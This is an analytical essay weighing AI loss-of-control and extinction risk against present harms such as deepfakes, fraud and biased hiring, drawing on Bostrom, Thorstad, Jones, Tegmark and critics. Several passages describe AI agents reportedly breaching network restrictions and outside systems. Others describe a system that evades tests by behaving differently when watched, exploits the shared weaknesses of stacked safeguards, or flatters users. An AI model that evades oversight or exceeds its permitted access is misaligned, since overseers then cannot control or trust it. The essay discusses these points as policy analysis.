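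One can care about the future without adding up possible lives. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project that people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. Both views also depend on future generations, and both make extinction especially bad. But neither measures how bad, so they don't settle how much present harm people should accept to avoid it.

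In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not rely on the astronomical version. They say it "overshoots" because it would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They argue that the interests of living people already justify spending much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and that a policy on this basis would lower existential risk by almost as much. It would mainly leave out projects such as refuges, which would help civilisation recover but do little for anyone alive today.

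### How small yearly risks add up

Yearly risks accumulate in the same way as the risk from one superintelligent system after another. If the probability of losing control is *h* in each year, the probability of losing it at some point within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 26% over 30 years. Bostrom gives a real example from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. That amounts to 9.5% over a century.

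By the same formula, a 1% yearly chance of a national blackout gives a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years, but power is then restored and the country is better prepared for the next one. After an irreversible loss, nobody can use what was learned, which is why Bostrom, like MIRI, thinks people have to get their precautions right the first time.

The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, which is unlikely for AI. The risk could fall as researchers learn how to control these systems, or rise as the systems become more capable. But the formula shows why lasting safety methods are worth much more than temporary ones. Halving the risk for one year lowers the 30-year total from 26.0% to 25.7%, while halving it in every year lowers the total to 14%.

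### What waiting is worth

Irreversibility gives a separate reason for caution, because it can be worth keeping a choice open until one knows more. Economists call Arrow and Fisher's version of this idea quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

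Suppose that developers can build AGI now or wait, and that there is a 90% chance the AGI will be controllable. Building a controllable AGI now gains 100, while building an uncontrollable one loses 50 a year until people correct the mistake. If the developers wait, they learn which kind it is but lose a tenth of the benefits, so a controllable AGI then gains only 90. If it is uncontrollable, they don't build it, and nothing is gained or lost.

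| | Correction after one year | No correction for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = **85** | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = **−10** |
| Wait, then decide | 0.9 × 90 = **81** | 0.9 × 90 = **81** |

The chance of failure and the damage per year are the same in both columns. Only the recovery time differs, and that reverses the choice. Waiting becomes the better choice once recovery takes longer than about 1.8 years, so this argument can apply to a loss far short of "game over".

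The example assumes that waiting reveals whether AGI can be controlled, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. If the developers learned nothing by waiting, they should go ahead at once in the first column, where waiting would be worth only 76, and never build AGI in the second, where zero is better than −10. A partial answer would still be valuable. If waiting produced a test that passed every controllable system but caught only half of the uncontrollable ones, waiting would be worth 31 in the second column. However, an AI system with the goal of escaping would try to pass the test.

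Fisher and Hanemann also ask where the information comes from. A botanist can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by going ahead, that strengthens the case for going ahead a little, and how far they should go depends on how much they must do to learn.

AI safety research resembles both cases. Researchers can study oversight and interpretability on existing models, but they may be unable to learn some facts about a superintelligence until one exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers have the finished system to work on. For many of the cases he models, he therefore favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor,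 slow to berth". This strategy treats an undeployed AGI as an exploratory well, and it works only if developers can contain the system while they study it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI got around the company's network restrictions, which is a reason to doubt that developers can.

Even in its strongest form, the option-value argument is about whether to build AGI yet, not how a government should divide its money between loss of control and other problems such as fraud. A country could postpone AGI and still spend its whole AI safety budget on catching scammers.

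### What the next unit of effort achieves

When dividing money between risks, the size of each risk matters less than how far a little more effort would lower it. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of killing everyone, which another billion dollars would lower by 0.01 percentage points, and a second has a 1% chance of doing so, which the same billion would lower by 0.1 points. The first danger is 20 times as likely, but spending the money on the second would save eight million lives in expectation, compared with 800,000 if it went to the first.

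The same method gives an exchange rate between extinction and present harms. If only the eight billion people now alive count, preventing 10,000 deaths is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in a million.

The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $50 million would save 10,000 lives, so the same amount spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1.25 in a million to do as much good. That seems a small reduction, and defenders of the priority claim may well be right that good research achieves it.

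Nobody can directly test how much safety work lowers the risk of extinction. Health researchers can give nets to some villages and not others and count the deaths, but there is only one humanity. Shulman and Thornley also point out that nothing has ever killed five billion people, so there are no past frequencies to use. Suppose the risk is 10% and the safety work lowers it by 1.25 in a million. A trial held to the usual clinical standards would need nearly two trillion Earths, half with the safety work and half without, to detect the difference. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often an overseer catches a deceptive model, but turning those results into a change in the probability of extinction is guesswork. An error of one in a million in that guess is enough to change which side of the comparison comes out ahead.

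In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The recommended spending depends on this value, the size of the risk, and how effectively spending reduces that risk.

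In his baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arises once, after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year. But if spending is only a fifth as effective, the best amount falls to zero, even though the risk is still 1%.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was zero in the 33.1% of runs where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026). This is probably true, but nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between zero and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally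 likely, and the 8.1% average partly reflects that assumption. He also compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, not with other ways of saving lives. His result supports spending far more on AI safety, but a country could do that by spending less on things like cars and restaurants, without cutting any programme against present harms.

### If the risk is hard to reduce

Jones's zeros are a numerical version of a common objection, that loss of control may be terrible but nobody knows how to make it less likely. Tegmark's own case lends this objection some support, because a more convincing argument that people cannot control a superintelligence weakens the reason to pay for research on controlling one.

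One reply is that if control is impossible, people can still lower the risk by not building the system, so the effort should go into treaties, limits on computing power and tool AI. This replaces an engineering problem with a political one, since the race between companies and countries makes it hard to stop. A political solution is not obviously hopeless, and because so little is known about what works, early efforts have extra value for what they teach. This is a good argument for spending some money on many approaches, but a much weaker one for always spending the next dollar on preventing loss of control.

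### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if future minds could run on computers, there might be room for at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, he argued, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. By this reasoning, almost any project with some imaginable connection to human survival would outrank curing malaria, and a rival project could outrank that one if its backers promised a still larger future. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

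In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls worrying in a 2016 book that politicians might take Bostrom's calculations literally as a guide to policy. Bostrom admits in a note that extremely small probabilities raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up value this way, and he offers his principle of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb.

Those who fear a loss of control usually reply that the risk is not tiny. Many of them put it at several per cent or more, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. This answers only half of the objection, because a single project may barely change the risk even if the total is large. But many worthwhile efforts have little effect individually, such as one driver wearing a seat belt, and a law that makes every driver wear one prevents many deaths. A government that sets national policy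 on AGI is in the lawmaker's position, so its decision need not rest on a tiny probability.

Counting only people now alive also limits the problem of fanaticism, because the stakes can never exceed eight billion lives. A reduction in risk smaller than one in eight billion is therefore worth less than saving one life for certain. Fanaticism is mainly a problem for the version of the argument that includes future generations, because its stakes have no such limit.

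### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future lives count, but challenges the astronomical version of the argument by asking how many of them people can expect to save. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long at a steady level of risk, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Estimates of 10% or 20% for this century are far higher.

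His *High risk, low reward* assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20%, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that some policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything that can be expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

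*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because the higher risk also leaves a shorter future to save. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. He tests it with a policy that cuts a 20% risk by a tenth. The policy is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, but less than half a century if the danger lasts 20 centuries. He compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying.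 It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short, because new technology created most of the danger and more technology is on the way. He considers the arguments that greater wisdom or wealth would make humanity safe, and finds neither strong enough. But his case has a large gap when applied to AGI, because he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk.

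Tegmark cannot easily use this gap, however. A superintelligence could make the future safe only if people built one and it went well, and he would rather they built tool AI. In a world that has only decided against AGI, each new generation could change its mind, so the yearly risk might never fall very far. To claim that preventing loss of control has astronomical value, he would need a reason to think the decision would last.

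The objection is much weaker if only living people count. Someone with 40 years left to live loses less than two of them, on average, to a background risk of 20% a century. Saving that person from a loss of control is therefore nearly as valuable as it would be without that risk.

### The victims of delay

Caution can also do harm, which is the subject of Bostrom's 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. He therefore rejects the comparison of AGI to Russian roulette and instead compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who will certainly die without a risky operation.

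His simplest model considers only living people, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

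In this model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, waiting often makes sense if the initial risk is substantial and safety research is progressing, but usually for only a few years. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the system soon becomes safe, and so does very slow progress, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. Caring less about distant years favours a longer wait if superintelligence would only lengthen life, but an earlier launch if it would also make life much better. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

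Häggström finds these conclusions reckless. In his view, most people would never accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and a calculation of life expectancy gives no weight to that preference. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble with humanity without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, though Bostrom acknowledges this and plans to treat them separately. The objection about consent is stronger because it would hold even if Bostrom's estimates were all correct, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

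Whether delaying AGI is worthwhile depends heavily on whether future people count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of those alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. If only living people count, and each death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives count as well, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough. The version of the argument that most people can accept therefore supports spending heavily on safety, but it supports a long delay only if the delay makes AGI considerably safer.

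## The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to spend at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, four researchers known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and listed harms that were already happening: AI companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was being concentrated in a few hands.

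They wrote that the letter addressed none of this, which was a little unfair. Another critical reply, AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, acknowledged that the letter asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The letter also recommended watermarks for synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues support. Their deeper disagreement with it is about who decides how AI develops. They see the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" that regulation can change, not as a future society has to adapt to. They want the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also want people already affected by AI to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering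 the output of AI systems.

Gebru and colleagues blame the letter's priorities on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future. That fairly describes Bostrom's calculation with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and the criticism does not apply to the version of the argument that counts only those deaths.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers including a vice president at Google, made a more moderate case in the magazine *Noema* later in 2023. They accept some research on the risk of extinction from AI but deny that this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that people would see it coming. They argue that a superintelligence would need people, and so have good reason to keep them alive, until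 mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves. Each step towards that automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

This is a good argument against expecting sudden extinction, but a weaker one against expecting a loss of control, because a system can escape control while it still needs people, much as a dictator can depend on farmers without answering to them. A checkpoint also helps only if somebody stops there, and Tegmark argues that competition makes everyone unwilling to be the one who stops.

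The *Noema* essay also compares rogue AI to an asteroid. Societies know that a large asteroid could wipe them out, but they spend little on deflecting one because an impact is so improbable, and the essay recommends the same attitude to rogue AI. In Tegmark's comparison, the asteroid is already on its way. The two comparisons lead to opposite policies only because they are based on very different probabilities.

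Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, is a current proponent of this view. According to the notes for his interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), he argues that the story of all-powerful AI, and the rules companies propose in response to it, make it harder to push for real solutions to the harms of generative AI.

Salvaggio also doubts the premise that AI will soon improve itself without people. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he attributes much of the recent progress to a training method that rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. This works well for code and mathematics, but he sees no reason to assume that it produces the judgement that research needs. He cites an experiment in which models tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers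 and the human researchers graded the results. The models handled the engineering but kept pursuing fruitless approaches when they should have started again.

The same article also reports contrary evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. If it is roughly right, AI can already speed up AI research a great deal while people still choose the direction. Salvaggio's evidence is therefore a reason to expect people to stay involved for now, but not to expect slow progress.

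### Harms with known victims

Present harms are certain, and their victims can be identified. A man arrested because facial recognition software mistook him for someone else can describe what happened and demand a remedy. A commentary in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests among the dangers of tools already on the market, along with deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

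Some of these harms are common. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025 records more than 22,000 complaints of crimes involving AI, with losses of about $893 million. These figures are probably too low, since a victim who sends money to a familiar voice on the phone may never find out that the voice was synthetic.

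The best-known figures on mental health come from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them.

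Nobody has a reliable count of the people whom automated decisions treat unfairly, partly because the victims seldom know. But experiments can show how the harm gets past human checks. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to pick job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With unbiased recommendations or none, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. They followed severely biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may therefore remove much less of the bias than employers would hope.

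AI-assisted cyberattacks have grown the fastest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, though in many of the cases investigators only suspect that AI was involved. The British agency added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the case for working on present harms, because defenders already know what to do.

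Several of these harms are irreversible for the victim. Suicide is permanent, and deepfakes and stolen medical records can resurface for decades because nobody can find every copy. Patients also can't change a diagnosis the way they would change a stolen password. By contrast, a bank can refund lost money, though banks often don't. Rejected job applicants and tenants could in principle appeal, but the security researcher Nicholas Carlini notes that people whom a model turns down for a flat have no way to learn why (Carlini, 2025, *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*), which makes an appeal hard to write.

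Even so, the size of these harms cannot justify putting them first. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, far more than any of the figures above. Someone who puts present harms first must therefore believe that the risk of extinction is far below 1%, that work to reduce it achieves very little, or that adding up expected deaths is the wrong way to set priorities.

The third option has a precedent in mine rescues. When miners are trapped underground, people spend far more on rescuing them than they would on preventing the same number of deaths by improving other mines. Some philosophers consider this a bias, but others think that a person who faces certain harm has a stronger claim to help than a person who faces a small risk of it. Fairness also matters, because workers who filter violent output for low wages are harmed so that other people can enjoy the product. An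 AI company owes those workers something regardless of the probability of extinction. But that obligation falls on the company, and it doesn't determine how a government should spend additional money.

Policies that address harms to known victims are also easier to evaluate. If a regulator bans an abusive app, it can check a year later whether fewer children report abuse, but nobody can check whether a policy has reduced the risk of extinction.

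### Who is responsible when AI "goes rogue"

Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that talk of powerful digital minds obscures this. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates their complaint. Newspapers reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Salvaggio objects in *The System From Nowhere*, an essay in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, that the word "rogue" leaves out most of the story. OpenAI had trained the model to find weaknesses in software, removed its cybersecurity safeguards and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. He attributes this to incompetence and to an industry in which every company has to hurry.

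Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes a similar point about later incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and American government databases. It appears that nobody had restricted them from doing so, which makes "rogue" an odd word for them. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for anything that lets people pass the blame along until it disappears. Houser thinks superintelligence is the ultimate example, because discussion of what AI might one day decide to do crowds out discussion of what its makers are doing now.

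Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds the same shift in official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but a 2023 revision removed the reference to humans. The EU's AI Act also left humans out, though it still described AI as designed. The UN panel's 2026 definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them or sets their goals. The panel also writes that chatbots "developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained them in a way that rewarded flattery and then chose to release them. Regulators can act on his description more easily than on the panel's, because it identifies a decision that a company could have made differently.

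Companies did make these decisions, and it matters that people say so. But Salvaggio's conclusion that "nobody is losing control of an emerging intelligence" doesn't follow, because a company can be to blame for releasing a system that people then can't control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can regain control, regardless of who is at fault or whether the system is truly intelligent.

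People can fear rogue AI and still hold its builders responsible. The common law holds keepers of wild animals responsible for the harm the animals do, even if the keepers were careful, because such animals act on their own. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that prosecutors should consider endangerment charges against those who build AI that could go rogue and kill people.

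The argument works best against the defence that a company's model did something nobody expected. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and this defence becomes less believable the more the company's executives have warned in public that their systems could escape control. Such warnings may weaken public anger at the companies, as Houser fears, but they could also strengthen a lawsuit against them.

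### Whom the fear serves

Critics also say that the fear of extinction is good for business. Salvaggio calls existential warnings "free advertising" because they present the product to investors and customers as immensely powerful. Houser adds that even a slowdown could suit companies that want more time to increase revenue before going public. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reports on an investigation claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic hyped scares about rogue AI while making the case for rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

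The most detailed version comes from AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions in Europe. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when the heads of American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies found a new method, drawing attention away from proven harms by warning of much larger ones in the future.

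He relies on the order of events. In 2021, the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while Europe was negotiating the AI Act and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, but none of them stopped developing AI. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

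Tegmark makes the opposite accusation against the same industry. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, he told the Guardian that big tech had distracted the world from the risk of extinction. He attributed the summit's broader agenda, which gave more room to matters such as privacy and jobs, to industry lobbying. He compared this to the tobacco companies' efforts to distract people, which he blamed for the decades that passed between the first studies linking smoking to lung cancer and serious regulation. The shift in attention continued at the 2025 Paris summit, where Brookings notes that policymakers turned away from existential risk, though this doesn't show that companies caused it.

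Both sides can explain the main fact in Kayser-Bril's story, that the executives who called for a pause did not pause. He takes this as a sign that they never meant it. Tegmark thinks they cannot stop alone, and he told the Guardian that a tobacco company would simply replace a chief executive who developed a conscience. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, records that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. Either a sincere company afraid of its rivals or an insincere one seeking publicity would do this.

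A more useful test is what a company would have to give up. A warning that leads only to voluntary rules takes nothing from it and may impress investors. Expensive licensing rules could even help a large company by keeping out smaller ones. But the ban on building AGI that Tegmark wants would end the main project of the companies that supposedly benefit from his fear. Strict rules on present harms would also be costly if, for example, they made companies pay for their training data or for every fraud their products assist. Companies therefore gain from whichever worry is less likely to produce binding rules. That can change from year to year, so Kayser-Bril may be right about Brussels in 2023 and Tegmark about Seoul in 2024.

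A fear can be both profitable and justified. The financial motive is a reason to give less weight to what company executives say about extinction and more to what people with nothing to sell say. But according to Tegmark, most AI researchers, including those who work on safety and on ethics, get money from big technology companies, either directly or through charities funded by technology fortunes. Dismissing one camp because of its funding would therefore mean dismissing much of the other too.

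### Learning to govern AI on real cases

For people who fear a loss of control, the most useful argument for putting present harms first is that governments learn to regulate AI by regulating the AI that already exists. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes this case in *Safeguarding AI* (2023), which recommends regulating "the AI harms right in front of us" now as the best preparation for possible existential risks. Similarly, Richards and colleagues end their essay with the hope that work on the probable harms may also prevent the existential one, which they consider improbable.

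Suppose a regulator investigates a hiring program for discrimination. It has to find out who trained the program and on what data, get access to test it, decide whether the developer or the employer is liable, and enforce the decision against a company with better lawyers. A regulator would need the same powers to inspect a possible superintelligence, and it would probably use them badly if it had never used them before the danger became obvious.

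This argument reverses the usual objection that present harms distract from the larger risk of losing control over AGI. A regulator that fails to prevent a present harm can also see what went wrong and try again, which MIRI says would not be possible with superintelligence.

But the lessons carry over only in part. A regulator can test a hiring program by sending it a thousand invented applications, but a system trying to escape control would have reason to behave differently when it was being tested. Officials who handle discrimination cases learn how to deal with companies, a skill they will certainly need, but not how to tell whether a system is hiding its goals. Legislation is also slow. The AI Act took three years to go from proposal to law, and in that time systems advanced from the level before ChatGPT to well beyond GPT-4.

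### Tegmark's reply and Carlini's spectrum

Tegmark supports more work on present harms, but he told the Guardian that ignoring the risk of extinction because of them would be like ignoring climate change because a hurricane is due this year. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* quotes him saying that people who worry about existential risk "have to support those who are warning about immediate harms", because they need those allies to get any safety standards.

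His other reply, that all other risks will stop mattering if superintelligence kills everyone, is weaker than it seems. Extinction in 2040 would cut off the future benefits of work on present harms, but it would still matter that somebody lost their savings in 2026. If the chance of extinction is 10%, that work loses at most a tenth of its expected value, which does not make it pointless.

Richards and colleagues think Tegmark's offer to support work on both present harms and extinction is naive. They argue that people, parliaments and funders have limited attention, so a danger as dramatic as extinction will crowd out the others even if no one intends it. Survey experiments on the public give some reason to doubt this. Richards and colleagues also claim that work on present harms does not impair work on extinction, though Tegmark's complaint about Seoul is that it does.

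Others who study present harms see no need to choose between addressing those harms and addressing future risks. VentureBeat reported that the policy scholar Alondra Nelson, who had served in the Biden administration, belongs to a working group whose members agree that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" are urgent.

Carlini, who wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, gives a reason for the two camps to cooperate. He places all the risks of AI on one spectrum, according to how capable a system has to be to cause them. Mass phishing needs models barely better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, mass unemployment needs much better ones, and extinction is further along. He says these risks have a common cause, which is that AI is "ruthlessly efficient". A human fraudster needs hours or days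 to research a single victim and may feel some shame about robbing the elderly. A model can do the same work without hesitation, in minutes and for a tiny fraction of the price.

Carlini also admits to an error. In 2019 he went to a dinner held by OpenAI to argue that its caution about GPT-2, an early language model, was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but only because it was too incompetent to do any, and he now thinks the people who worried about its successors had the better argument. Anyone who puts present harms first because current systems cannot do worse is reasoning as Carlini did in 2019.

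Carlini's spectrum describes well how capable a system must be to cause each harm, but it leaves out whether people can recover from that harm. If Tegmark is right about superintelligence, there is a point on the spectrum beyond which they cannot. People who accept the whole spectrum can still disagree about how near that point is, and those who think it is far off have a good reason to start with the nearest harms.

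## The case that control would slip slowly and could be regained

Tegmark's argument depends on there being a point after which people can no longer correct their mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, doubt that AI has one. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and through people's choices. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep controlling, not that its effects will be minor. Tegmark, by contrast, called AI "a new species" in Lisbon.

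### From ability to power

New technologies spread in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people try the products, and organisations eventually rebuild their work around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and AI code editors as an example of a product, and stresses the large gap between models and products. The final stage is usually the slowest. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit.

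If AI spreads the same way, it will gain power over important things only as fast as people grant it, and people are slow to do so where mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital that lets AI summarise notes may wait years before it lets AI prescribe drugs, and it can later withdraw that permission. Losing control would take a long series of decisions, most of them reversible when people made them.

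This reasoning is weakest inside the AI companies, where Tegmark's story begins, because their researchers adopt new models almost at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its staff use AI, puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000. If a system escaped from such a company, slow adoption in places like hospitals would not delay it.

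Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI could escape control without being able to overpower people, because they distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. People today have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but are far more powerful because of tools, institutions and shared knowledge. A superhuman AI would therefore face people equipped with AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI could do little better than skilled humans at some tasks, such as forecasting political events, because chance limits how well anyone can do.

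This is a useful correction to MIRI's comparison with Stockfish. The chess program beats everyone from an equal position, but it would lose to a decent club player if it started without its queen and rooks. People likewise start with nearly all the power. However, a system can acquire power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. The starting advantage people need depends on how much more capable the system is than they are, and no one has measured that for a superintelligence.

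### Many layers of control

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea that developers either build control into a model or don't. Without relying on the model to have good goals, operators can restrict it to the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does, cut it off automatically when it behaves oddly, and use other AI to look for weaknesses before an attacker does.

Suppose four safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if the system has a trick that defeats all four at once in 1% of cases, about one in 100 gets past, and a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Ordinary accidents resemble the independent case, but an intelligent opponent would look for the shared weakness, which is why Aguirre's point that control is adversarial matters here.

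Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it would be reckless to put an AI system in charge of something critical before it had proved reliable on smaller things, and they expect companies and regulators to insist on such a record. MIRI warns that this record could mislead, because a capable system would behave well until it was in a position to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, to be worked on before and after release like other faults. They may be right about today's models, whose deceptions researchers often catch. The two sides disagree about whether this view would hold for a system that is better at deceiving its testers than they are at detecting deception.

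Their policy follows from uncertainty as much as from optimism. Since forecasts of AI differ so widely, they prefer measures that would help in many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, and it includes secure networks, backup systems, good incident reporting and widely available defensive tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, summarises the essay as arguing that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. For example, a rule that let only a few companies build advanced AI would concentrate power and create a small number of targets whose failure would affect everyone.

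Resilience helps against many kinds of attacker. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI. But resilience means recovering after a disaster, so it is worth little against one that prevents recovery. It can replace Tegmark's proposed ban on AGI only if such a disaster is very unlikely, which Narayanan and Kapoor have to establish through their broader argument.

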